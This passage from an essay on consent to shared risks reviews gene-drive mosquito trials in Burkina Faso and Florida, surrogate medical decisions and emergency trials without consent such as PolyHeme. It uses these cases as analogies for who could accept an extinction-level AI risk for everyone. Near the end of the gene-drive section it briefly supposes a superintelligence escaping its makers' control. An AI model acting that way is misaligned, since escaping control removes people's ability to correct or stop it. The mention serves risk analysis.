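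Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

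The audience was far from typical, since even before the talk its median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title probably take the danger seriously already, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and his interviewer ran it themselves.

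The study still suggests that about an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates considerably. Most members of a citizen panel would be newcomers, so its organisers would have to take this into account. The change at Harvard would not have affected the decision of the woman with a 1% limit, who would refuse at either 50% or 70%, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose estimate started near their own limit.

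The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but the survey didn't test whether they could explain why LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree. A better experiment would randomly assign people who had not chosen the topic to spend an hour listening to Soares, Newport or both, and then test how well they understood each side. If those who heard only Soares refused a launch and those who heard only Newport accepted it, their answers would mostly reflect whom they had heard.

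## Community consent: gene drives and engineered mosquitoes

Researchers who test modified mosquitoes outdoors also have to explain uncertain risks to the public, and they can't limit the test to people who agree to it. A mosquito that hatches in a willing household's garden may fly into the house next door. Many have therefore sought community consent instead of asking each resident.

The difficulty is greatest with a gene drive, a genetic change built so that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. As *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy* explains, a drive can spread rapidly through a wild population even if it gives its carriers no advantage. Suppose one mosquito in 1,000 carries a drive that is always inherited and doesn't affect survival. A mosquito in the next generation lacks the drive only if both its parents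 lacked it, so each generation squares the proportion without it. That proportion falls from 99.9% to about 36% after ten generations and below 2% after twelve. An ordinary gene would still be about as rare as at the start.

Scientists hope to use gene drives against malaria by reducing the number of mosquitoes that transmit it or by making them unable to carry the parasite. A drive that worked would spread far beyond its release site, and nobody in its path could opt out. The projects in Burkina Faso and Florida used modified mosquitoes without a drive, so they faced an easier version of the consent problem.

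### Four signatures at Bana

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium that hopes to eventually release gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. It began with sterile males, which don't bite and can't pass on their modification. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is the project's own account of how it sought the agreement of Bana, a farming village about 20 km from Bobo-Dioulasso. Bana had roughly 980 inhabitants in 2012, according to *Motivations and expectations driving community participation in entomological research projects*.

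The researchers first studied how the village makes decisions. They held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions, then drew up a list of people who could speak for Bana. They checked the list with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and asked a meeting of the whole village to confirm it. The researchers and villagers discussed at length how to record the decision, because the villagers valued a person's word while the researchers needed written evidence. The chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council eventually signed a form on everyone's behalf. The representatives gave their approval in 2018, and the project planned to have them confirm it verbally in 2019.

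The form came with an information sheet about the mosquitoes, the purpose of the release and its possible risks and benefits. The project also used 22 illustrated panels and, after villagers asked for more variety, a play. Villagers were told that the release would not reduce malaria, since its purpose was to learn how long the males survived and how far they flew. The project also had to teach basic facts, such as that male mosquitoes do not transmit malaria. Anyone who believed they did would have badly misjudged a plan to release thousands of males. The share of surveyed villagers who believed this fell from 78% in 2014 to 10% by 2019.

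The project asked for a decision only after an audit had found that people in Bana understood the essentials. Two of the auditors worked for Target Malaria and the third was an outside expert. About four months before the release, the researchers also surveyed all 130 households, usually questioning the head. Of 148 people who answered, 143 agreed to the research. Pare Toe and colleagues report that only 56% could describe what was going to happen, although their counts (76 of 126) give 60%. The others knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified, but many people evidently agreed to a release they couldn't describe.

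The village had the right to refuse the release, and the national biosafety agency issued its permit only after the representatives had signed. Each household could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes indoors, but couldn't refuse the release. On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile males and 8,500 unmodified siblings in the village, where the five people who hadn't agreed also lived.

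Pare Toe and colleagues report that no villager brought up an individual right to refuse the release, and they conclude that the group's decision took precedence over individual ones. People in Bana may well see it that way, but a villager who disagreed with the chief might also have kept quiet, especially when the person asking worked for the project the chief had approved.

### Engagement and acceptance

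The journalist Moloo (2018) visited the area twice and came away with a different impression. In the centre of Bana, people with political authority knew about the project and were surprisingly hostile to her. On the outskirts, people talked more freely but knew much less, and all their information came from Target Malaria. In the nearby village of Nasso, the authorities had met the project's staff but still had questions about possible harm. *Burkina Faso's Mosquito Controversy* (Klima der Gerechtigkeit, 2018), her field report, adds that many residents didn't know who was paying for the research.

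Neither account is independent. Moloo made her first trip with two activists, one of whom was campaigning for a moratorium on gene drives, and she doesn't say how many people she interviewed. The project surveyed the whole village, but its own staff asked the questions. The two accounts can both be true, because Moloo visited before the survey and talked to people in places it didn't cover. Even the project's auditors had found that understanding was weaker outside Bana.

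Moloo's main charge is that the villagers had not given informed consent. She also noticed that Target Malaria avoided the word "consent" in favour of "engagement" and "community acceptance", which she took as a sign that its leaders might already have decided to go ahead. The document that Bana's representatives signed was an acceptance form. The field's own guidance also lends her suspicion some support. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, a set of recommendations by a scientific working group, lists "gaining acceptance of the research" among the reasons for engagement. A medical ethicist would worry if a surgeon described talking to patients as a way of gaining acceptance for surgery.

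GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, complained that the villagers would get no protection from malaria but would face some risk from biting females released by accident. The project had told the villagers about the lack of benefit, so this isn't evidence of deception, but the lack of benefit makes their near-unanimous agreement harder to interpret. Some villagers may have wanted to help research that could one day save their grandchildren, and 43 young people from the village had received training to collect mosquitoes for the project.

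Target Malaria replied that it was "not logistically possible" to get consent from every affected person, and that the rule of individual consent belongs to medical research, not public health. Pare Toe and colleagues add that critics who call villagers guinea pigs never mention the biosafety agency's public consultation or the ethics committee that reviewed the agreement procedure. They concede that outsiders could see little of either process and that nobody published the findings before the release. Inter Pares' *Stopping the unstoppable* disputes that the consultation was adequate, and reports that opponents learned the agency had approved the release without first consulting citizens, which the law required.

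The same working group also recommended an open exchange of ideas that could improve the product. It is possible to try to persuade people and still respect their refusal, as doctors often do. The best test of Target Malaria's sincerity would have been whether it left after a refusal, but Bana never refused.

### The government steps in

The next release was at Souroukoudingan, another village near Bobo-Dioulasso. The mosquitoes again had no gene drive, but this time the males were fertile and nearly all their offspring would be male. According to Target Malaria (2025), the biosafety and environmental agencies issued permits in July 2025, a national ethics committee approved the study, and the villages agreed. The researchers released about 16,000 males on 11 August.

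A week later, police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reports that the police sealed the laboratories as crime scenes and searched the staff for mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the science ministry announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The researchers killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to spray Souroukoudingan with insecticide.

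The government gave a lack of public support as one reason. Kupferschmidt says a disinformation campaign preceded the raid, and APA News (2025) notes that a Burkinabè coalition monitoring biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Whatever people thought, the military government that took power in 2022 had no electoral mandate to speak for the public, and it overruled its own agencies and a village that had said yes.

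The villagers' agreement was necessary but not sufficient. That can be reasonable, because a village shouldn't be able to authorise something that endangers the rest of the country, and these males could at least pass on their modification. But stopping the research harms other people too. Pare Toe and colleagues put the country's malaria deaths at 14,000 a year. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the halt disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda.

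### Key Haven and the rest of the Keys

Officials in Florida held a vote on a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec had developed male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes whose offspring die before adulthood. This species spreads dengue and Zika, and Key West had a dengue outbreak in 2009–10. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, which has a board of five elected commissioners, then considered the trial. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes, Key West* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that only half the community had heard of the proposal, and that half of those supported it.

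The district chose Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people on an island near Key West. KFF Health News' *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Split A Straw-Poll Vote In The Florida Keys* (2016) says the district chose it partly because the surrounding seawater would keep the insects in. "No Consent" signs went up around the neighbourhood. Federal regulators approved the trial in August 2016. Because many residents objected, the district put two non-binding questions on the November ballot, one for Key Haven and one for Monroe County, which includes all of the Keys.

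Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the results:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

Most of the commissioners had promised to follow the public vote, Scientific American reported, but there were two results. On 19 November they ruled out Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* reports that this passed by three votes to two, and that the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, said only two precincts in the county had voted no. He planned to look for a site where people had voted yes.

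This was a sensible compromise, and it gave a small neighbourhood an effective veto that it had no legal right to, even though county voters outnumbered its own by more than 60 to one. But Key Haven's opponents avoided the trial because they lived close together. Other opponents in the county were scattered among neighbours who had voted yes, so a site chosen for its favourable vote would still expose some of them. If the same number of opponents had been spread evenly across the Keys, there might have been no precinct that voted no, and so none for the board to exempt.

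The releases began only in 2021. Medical Xpress' *Modified mosquitoes to fight illness in Florida Keys* (2021) lists six sites: two on Cudjoe Key, one on Ramrod Key and three on Vaca Key. The plan was for fewer than 12,000 mosquitoes to emerge each week for about 12 weeks. Milius reports that staff put the boxes of eggs on selected private properties, so the owners presumably had a say that their neighbors didn't.

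By then Oxitec was using a different mosquito. Keys Weekly reported that the 2016 votes concerned the company's first-generation mosquito. That version left no surviving offspring. In the newer version only the female offspring die, so males can pass the gene on for several generations. The 2016 votes therefore did not clearly show that voters accepted the newer mosquito. At a later board meeting, speakers asked for a delay, an outside review of the science or another referendum, but the district went ahead without a second vote. Oxitec announced in 2022 that none of the females with the gene had reached adulthood, although the trial was too small to show whether the method reduces disease.

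Resnik (2024) says in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* that one could regard the Florida case as a model of fair, democratic decision-making about biological risks. The company got official permission, citizens voted and petitioned, and Key Haven didn't have to accept a risk it had rejected. He argues that informed consent suits laboratory workers who choose a dangerous job, but that society has to decide through democratic processes which risks the neighbours should bear.

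He also reports critics' objections to the case. Three federal agencies claimed jurisdiction in turn, which confused both the public and the company. The Food and Drug Administration, one of the three, received 2,649 public comments, and it isn't clear what difference they made. The district's "engagement" mostly meant giving people scientific information, with little discussion. Early polls were favourable, but opinion turned after environmental groups began a media campaign. Goodman complained that Key Haven's voters had received bad information. The district and Oxitec also tried to persuade the public, including with a billboard that showed an insect tracing a heart-shaped path, according to *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes Have Come to the U.S. Will They Work?* (de la Garza, 2021).

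*Oxitec and MosquitoMate in the United States* reconstructs the case from public records and news coverage, and finds a gap between how the public expected the decision to be made and how officials made it. A non-binding referendum makes such a gap more likely, because someone who votes no naturally expects the vote to count, while the board is free to treat it as advice.

### Who has to agree

In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*. As Pare Toe and colleagues summarise it, the report distinguishes three groups. Communities live near enough to a release site to have a tangible and immediate interest in the release. Stakeholders may live elsewhere but have a professional or personal interest, as malaria doctors and environmental campaigners do. Publics have neither connection, but their hopes, fears and values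 can contribute to a democratic decision. Target Malaria asked the community for its agreement, and mainly informed and consulted the other two groups.

The Academies' report doesn't say explicitly when field trials require informed consent. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, try to fill that gap. They think researchers may need a person's consent in three situations:

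1. They take her blood or other clinical data, for example to measure new malaria infections.
2. She answers their surveys or questionnaires.
3. They enter her home or property to release or collect mosquitoes, and record its location because the exact spot matters to the study.

Ethics committees can waive even these requirements. Living near a release isn't enough to make someone's consent necessary, because consent protects research subjects and the researchers aren't doing anything directly to the neighbours. Most trials release male mosquitoes, which don't bite and are meant to compete with wild males for mates. On this view, asking everyone nearby for permission would misuse informed consent and obstruct important science.

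This argument is persuasive about research ethics, but a person can have a claim against a risk without being a research subject. People who live beside an explosives factory have an interest in whether it explodes, even though they aren't subjects of its experiments. Kolopack and colleagues accept that how to authorise a trial fairly is a critically important question, and that individual consent is only a small part of the answer. Their point about males is also weaker for gene drives, because a drive that spread through a population would usually end up in the females, which bite, as well as the males.

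Consent from every household is sometimes practical. *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns* reports that researchers in Cairns, Australia, decided to seek written consent from each household in two pilot suburbs before releasing mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at transmitting dengue. Target Malaria also questioned someone in every household in Bana, so logistics can't explain why it didn't ask each of them for consent there. The obstacle was that the release could not have gone ahead if the five people who hadn't agreed had each held a veto.

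Participants in a workshop that Target Malaria organised with two African research bodies recommended the term "community agreement" instead of "consent". *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports that they found "consent" too closely tied to individual rights. They defined community agreement as permission to proceed on negotiated conditions, "with all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval". But they acknowledged that people who disagree can't opt out. If those people count as relevant stakeholders, the definition requires unanimity, which the new term was supposed to avoid.

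The workshop recommended that dissenters help design the decision procedure in advance, so that they could accept how the community decided even if they disliked the result. It also recommended letting communities change or end an agreement as the research went on. That works for a series of laboratory studies and small trials, but a village that withdraws its agreement after a self-sustaining drive has spread can't get its old mosquitoes back.

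### Free, prior and informed consent

A stricter standard comes from the rights of Indigenous peoples. Free, prior and informed consent is a group's permission, given without pressure, before a project starts and with an understanding of what it involves. On 29 November 2018, at a conference in Egypt, the 196 countries of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity applied this idea to gene drives. ETC Group's *A Question of Consent* (2019) quotes their decision, which asks that, before a release, a project have "sought or obtained" either free, prior and informed consent or "approval and involvement" from "potentially affected" Indigenous and local communities.

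Both uses of "or" weaken the requirement. A project might claim to have met it by seeking consent and failing to get it, or by involving people in some other way. Moloo describes the decision as imposing a duty to obtain consent, which is stronger than its wording. ETC Group (2018), a campaign organisation that worked with her, said that Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso "in no way" met the new standard. The standard covered gene-drive organisms and not the sterile males at Bana, although the project presented those males as a first step towards a gene drive.

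Workshop participants thought that free, prior and informed consent suited Target Malaria less well, partly because the project wasn't working in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples. But the decision also covers local communities, and Bana is surely one. The law is weaker still in practice because, as *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* notes, such treaties apply only to countries that have joined them and written them into national law. The United States has never joined the convention.

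The hardest question is how far the "potentially affected" community extends. Moloo writes that mosquitoes can travel hundreds of miles on winds 40 to 290 metres up, so people far from the release site would have to consent too. During the 2018 negotiations, the African campaigner Bassey-Orovwuje said, "In Africa we are all potentially affected." Almost 170,000 people signed a petition against the Florida trial, more than four times as many as voted on it in the whole county, so most signers must have lived elsewhere. By the Academies' definitions, signers from elsewhere were at most stakeholders, though some probably considered themselves part of the affected community.

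The workshop participants wanted communities to help draw their own boundaries, but whoever decides whom to invite to that discussion has already drawn a provisional one. For a small release, the mosquitoes' flying range is a reasonable starting point. Thizy and colleagues admit that the people affected by a drive that crossed borders might share no interests, culture or system of government. The participants had no solution for communities that reached different decisions, and they didn't consider one urgent because trials on that scale were still some way off.

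Gene-drive mosquitoes are getting closer to use. In June 2026, allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reported that scientists at a national conference had backed gene-drive mosquitoes that can't transmit the malaria parasite. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces another trial of modified insects. In November, the news site SciDev.Net asked in *Malaria control* (2026) who controls the risks and rules as gene-drive research nears Africa.

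Burkina Faso's decision to end the project may not protect it from a gene drive. Mali and Ghana, which both border Burkina Faso, have also had research teams in Target Malaria. If either approved a gene-drive release, mosquitoes could carry the drive into Burkina Faso without anyone there having agreed. But if Burkina Faso could forbid its neighbours to release one, it would be deciding for millions of people who might want to be rid of malaria.

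### When the community is everyone

This problem is most extreme for an extinction-level risk from AI. Under the National Academies' definitions, everyone on Earth would belong to the community, leaving no separate stakeholders or publics. But that community has no chief, council or village meeting. Bana's four signatories each spoke for about 250 people, many of whom they must have known personally, while four signatories for humanity would each speak for about two billion strangers.

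Florida's solution wouldn't work for AI either. The commissioners respected Key Haven's vote by moving the trial to other islands, but an AI company that moved its computers from California to Texas would leave Californians in as much danger as before. A country that refused the risk would be exposed to it along with those that accepted. Majority rule can expose dissenters to a risk they rejected anywhere, but in the Keys one group of them could avoid it because they lived on a separate island.

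A superintelligence launch would put everyone in danger, so finding an impartial auditor is also harder. An auditor from another country could assess Bana's procedure without having to live with the mosquitoes. The auditor of a launch could at least avoid taking the company's money. The workshop's participants worried that if a mosquito project paid for its own evaluation, people might doubt that the evaluation was independent.

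Mosquito researchers can also start with small trials. The Florida trial covered six sites and used untreated places nearby for comparison. Oxitec had already tested its earlier mosquito in Brazil and the Cayman Islands, so Key Haven's voters could ask what had happened there. The release of sterile males at Bana showed how modified mosquitoes fly and survive, but not how a gene drive would spread through a continent. AI companies also test models before releasing them, and people learn something about the next model from each release. But a weaker model may be as poor a guide to a superintelligence as the sterile males were to a gene drive, and there is no separate place to try a superintelligence first.

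Small trials also leave time to reconsider. When Burkina Faso's government changed its mind in August 2025, a team with insecticide could still go to one village and kill the mosquitoes there. A gene drive would remove that option within a few generations of mosquitoes. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control might make the decision to launch it irreversible on the first day, so people would need to be able to refuse before the launch.

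## Consent given by others in medicine: surrogates and emergency trials

A woman who arrives at a hospital in a coma can't accept or refuse a ventilator, so someone else has to decide for her. Doctors deal with this kind of proxy consent every day, and their rules are an obvious model for anyone who wants a small group to accept a risk on behalf of eight billion people.

### Two ways to decide for someone else

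A surrogate is a person who decides for an incapacitated patient. Patients can appoint one in advance. If they haven't, doctors in most US states go down the state's ranked list of relatives until they find someone.

A surrogate can decide by *substituted judgment*, trying to make the choice the patient would have made, or by *best interests*, choosing whatever would be best for the patient. Suppose a man with advanced dementia catches pneumonia. He used to say he would rather die than live like that, but he now enjoys his meals and hums along to the radio. His daughter will probably refuse the antibiotics if she goes by substituted judgment, but she may well accept them if she goes by his best interests.

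American practice puts substituted judgment first. Best interests is the fallback when nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, or when the patient is a small child who has never had settled views. Families don't always follow this order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

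### How often surrogates are right

A surrogate who goes by substituted judgment has to predict what the patient would choose. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Researchers had described hypothetical situations to patients, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation. They then separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*), while random guesses at yes-or-no answers would be right half the time.

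Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Surrogates may do worse in real decisions than in these hypothetical ones, because they are grieving and under stress.

Later evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. A few of those studies found that surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss treatment or values. However, *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, concludes that such conversations may not make much difference.

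A high rate of correct predictions by surrogates can be misleading when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a standard clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But nearly all the patients wanted the drug and nearly all the surrogates predicted that they would, so patients and surrogates paired at random would have agreed about 95% of the time. When the question was whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial instead of taking the standard drug, surrogates did no better than chance.

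*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that a surrogate may sincerely try to follow her partner's wishes and still get them wrong because the two tolerate different amounts of risk. This source of error matters particularly for decisions about risk.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude statistical rule based on surveys of strangers. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. On a set of relatively easy scenarios, the rule was about as accurate as surrogates who knew the patients (78.5% versus 78.4%).

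If a surrogate's authority came from accuracy, a hospital could replace the patient's husband with this rule. Many people would object, because they care who decides as well as what gets decided. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about a computerised version of the idea. Most liked it as an aid, but many thought the surrogate should still determine how to make the decision.

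### Trials without consent

In an emergency there may be no time to find a surrogate. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient anyway, but testing a new treatment on her is harder to justify. Since 1996 an American rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency trials to enrol people without anyone's consent. An institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research, has to approve each trial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires the board, with the agreement of a doctor who has no other part in the trial, to find that:

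- the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and research is necessary to find out whether the new one is safe and effective
- the patients can't consent, treatment must start before their legal representatives could do so, and there is no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance
- taking part could directly benefit the patients, animal and other preclinical studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the alternatives
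- researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception
- researchers will try to reach each patient's representative in the time available and ask for consent or, failing that, ask a relative whether he or she objects
- researchers or the board will consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come
- those communities will receive public information about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial, and about the results afterwards
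- an independent committee will monitor the data.

Researchers must also tell patients as soon as possible that they are in a trial and can leave it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, received about 90 comments on its draft. Most were favourable, but 16 opposed it, and some critics recalled experiments in Nazi Germany. The agency replied in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) that a patient's own consent is better than a representative's, which is better than using the exception. If researchers can reasonably identify likely patients beforehand, they must ask them and may enrol only those who say yes, which excludes people who never decide. The agency also said it would not consider a rule that let researchers skip consent where people would refuse if asked.

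The rule does not treat consultation as consent. FDA's guidance on the rule, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), says that a community can't consent on behalf of its members, so four signatures like those at Bana could not have enrolled anyone in one of these trials. Consultation shows respect for the people who might be enrolled and gives the review board their views before it decides whether to approve, change or reject the plan.

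UT Health San Antonio tells researchers that its board will probably approve a trial if consultation shows a "positive consensus" in the community. That gives public opinion some power to stop a trial, but an individual who disagrees can't stop one. The FDA encourages researchers to help people opt out, for example with a bracelet, but doesn't require them to.

### The PolyHeme trial

Northfield Laboratories designed PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, for patients who are bleeding heavily and have no access to blood. Most ambulances carry only saline, a salt solution that replaces lost fluid but can't deliver enough oxygen. In 2003, the FDA approved a trial under the emergency rule. Ambulance crews gave badly injured patients either PolyHeme or saline at random. At the hospital, the saline group received blood as needed, but the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme for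 up to 12 hours after the injury, or until they had received six units.

Each hospital consulted its own community. Loyola, in Chicago, took more than 20 steps, including leaflets in churches and schools, a website, a phone line and two-hour public meetings. Goodman (2004), in *Nonconsensual science*, reports that the meetings drew between zero and five people, some of them investors in the company. She wondered whether people stayed away because they didn't expect to end up in the trial. In Denver, staff gave 20-minute talks to local groups and handed out an anonymous survey, according to *Ethical questions raised by emergency blood trial*.

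At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, most of the people who attended the meetings approved. Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital* (2005) said that anyone who objected could write, phone or email for an "opt out" bracelet. They would have had to wear it every day in case they were shot or hit by a car. Residents who hadn't heard of the trial couldn't opt out, and there were probably many of them. The bioethicist Glenn McGee told Agres, in *Controversial blood trial continues*, that a "shockingly small number" of people in the communities surveyed knew about the trial. Twice as many knew in Albany, where he worked, as in any other surveyed area.

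The main dispute was about what happened after patients reached the hospital. Three ethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, supported emergency research without consent and accepted the comparison of PolyHeme with saline in the ambulance. But hospitals have blood, which the ethicists considered a satisfactory treatment. They argued that once suitable blood was available, the exception should end and doctors should need consent to withhold it. They also suspected that the 12-hour period imitated a battlefield, where evacuation can take that long. If so, the extra risk would have served soldiers overseas and not the patients who bore it.

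In March 2006 Grassley (2006), then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, sent the ethicists' open letter to the FDA and asked officials to answer it. By then some review boards had refused to approve the trial, and four of the 31 hospitals had suspended recruitment. A Northfield spokeswoman said the study met the rule's criteria and cited growing evidence that early transfusions can harm trauma patients' immune systems. The ethicists agreed that blood has drawbacks and that a comparison was worth making, but said it should include only patients who had consented.

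The trial enrolled 714 patients at 29 hospitals. Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the control group. Among patients treated according to the plan, the figures were 11.1% and 9.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that PolyHeme killed anyone. The researchers considered its balance of benefits and risks favourable where blood is unavailable, but half the patients had reached hospital within 26 minutes. PolyHeme never won approval, and according to *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, a recent review, the trial's design made it impossible to be sure that the product worked in the remote settings it was meant for.

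The ethicists' objection would have been just as strong if PolyHeme had led to fewer deaths than blood. It also shows a limit of consultation, because few people at a 20-minute talk would notice that a trial's legal justification no longer applied once patients reached the hospital. Some of the review boards did notice, and they had the power to reject the trial.

The FDA later issued more detailed draft guidance on consultation. The agency presented this as a routine review of a ten-year-old rule, according to The Scientist's *FDA Reviewing Informed Consent Rules*. Trials without prior consent continue, and the Canadian position statement *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (Peddle, Greene and colleagues, June 2026) supported them for transfusion research if people are told how to opt out.

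### How many people would agree

Researchers often use surveys to consult the public. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) compiles the survey results that 27 trials had sent to the FDA, covering 42,448 people. Researchers surveyed some of them through random phone calls. The others were "convenience" samples, meaning whoever the researchers could reach at places like community meetings and fairs. The table shows how many approved.

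| What people approved of | Random calls | Convenience samples | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling people without consent, in principle | 68.2% | 53.8% | 58.4% |
| Enrolling a member of their family | 73.3% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| Being enrolled themselves | 70.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Holding the trial in their community | 80.6% | 89.9% | 86.5% |

More people would allow a trial in their community than would join it themselves. The gaps are only approximate because different people answered different questions, but a board that asked only about the community would overestimate people's willingness to join. The same could happen with AI. More people may say yes to "Should this project go ahead?" than to "Do you accept this risk to your own life?", even though they can't approve a launch that endangers everyone without accepting the risk to themselves.

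Acceptance also varies with how people are consulted. Fehr, Pentz and Dickert (2015), in *Learning From Experience*, reviewed nine studies and found that between 45% and 93% of people would accept being enrolled, with most results between 64% and 80%. Acceptance was higher after meetings than in surveys, and it depended on the wording of the question. *Consulting Communities When Patients Cannot Consent* (2014) questioned 2,612 people whom 12 American centres had consulted about a brain injury trial. Those who had taken part in discussions understood the study better and were more willing to join than those who had only filled in a survey. Some may have been more willing because of this better understanding. But people who come to meetings may already be more favourable, and it is harder to refuse a doctor in person.

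The people consulted also differed from those enrolled in the trials. Feldman and colleagues found that men made up 43% of those surveyed but 66% of those enrolled. In the United States, African Americans made up 17% of those surveyed but 29% of those enrolled. Groups with more men or more African Americans tended to be less favourable, so the surveys probably overstated approval among the people most likely to be enrolled.

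About 16% of respondents said they would not want to be enrolled themselves. Trials under the emergency rule have enrolled more than 45,000 people, so if the same share felt that way, roughly 7,000 took part in research they would have refused. Most of them would have had no practical way to refuse. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* questioned 93 patients and surrogates after a later trial, which gave plasma to patients in air ambulances. None had heard of the trial through its public announcements or known that they could opt out, and 8.6% said they would have opted out, but 88% agreed with having been enrolled without consent. Their approval is reassuring, but it could not authorize the enrollment because they gave it afterward.

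### Proxies for people who can answer

Medicine generally accepts a proxy's consent when the patient can't consent, the proxy is close to her or properly appointed, and the risk is taken for her benefit. There are exceptions. Parents, for example, may enrol a child in research that doesn't benefit the child, but only if the risk is very small. A panel that accepted an extinction-level risk from AI on everyone else's behalf would have trouble meeting any of the three conditions.

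Most of the people exposed to AI are competent adults who can answer for themselves, and they are easy to identify in advance because everyone is at risk. If the emergency rule applied to a launch, the company would have to ask all of them and treat anyone who didn't reply as having refused.

The FDA counts undue delay as a reason why a trial may be impracticable without the exception, and a company could argue that asking billions of people would take years. But AI companies are short of time mainly because they are racing one another, while a bleeding patient has only minutes because of her injuries. Appointing a proxy also wouldn't solve the problem that nobody can opt out of a launch. A surrogate decides for a patient who can't speak, and may not overrule a competent patient who has refused. A panel that said yes to a launch would be overruling people who had already said no.

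Children and people with severe dementia need someone to decide for them. Their parents and other relatives are the obvious candidates, and many of them would refuse.

A panel's authority is also doubtful, although it may not need to be close to the people it speaks for. The law makes a wife the surrogate for her unconscious husband even if he never chose her, and a parliament could similarly appoint a panel by law. But he could have named his sister instead, and his wife's authority ends when he wakes up. People who distrusted the panel would need some comparable way to replace it. Members chosen by lottery might predict the public's choices fairly well, as the statistical rule predicted patients' choices, but its accuracy didn't give it a surrogate's authority. The companies have an even weaker claim to consent for the public, just as nobody would have let Northfield's chief executive consent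 for the patients in his own trial.

A wrong guess by a panel could also expose billions of people to a risk they would have refused, whereas a wrong guess by a surrogate affects one patient, who receives a treatment she would have refused or misses one she wanted.

Whether the risk is for people's own good depends on who they are. To a dying patient, a launch may look a little like an emergency treatment. But if the PolyHeme patients bore extra risk for the benefit of soldiers, a farmer who will never receive the new medicine is in the same position. The FDA accepted that emergency trials also help future patients, but said that this was not the basis for the exception, which required a possible benefit to each subject.

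Emergency trials enrol patients one after another, so the monitoring committee can look at the early deaths and recommend stopping to protect later patients. A launch would lack this further safeguard, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to protect.

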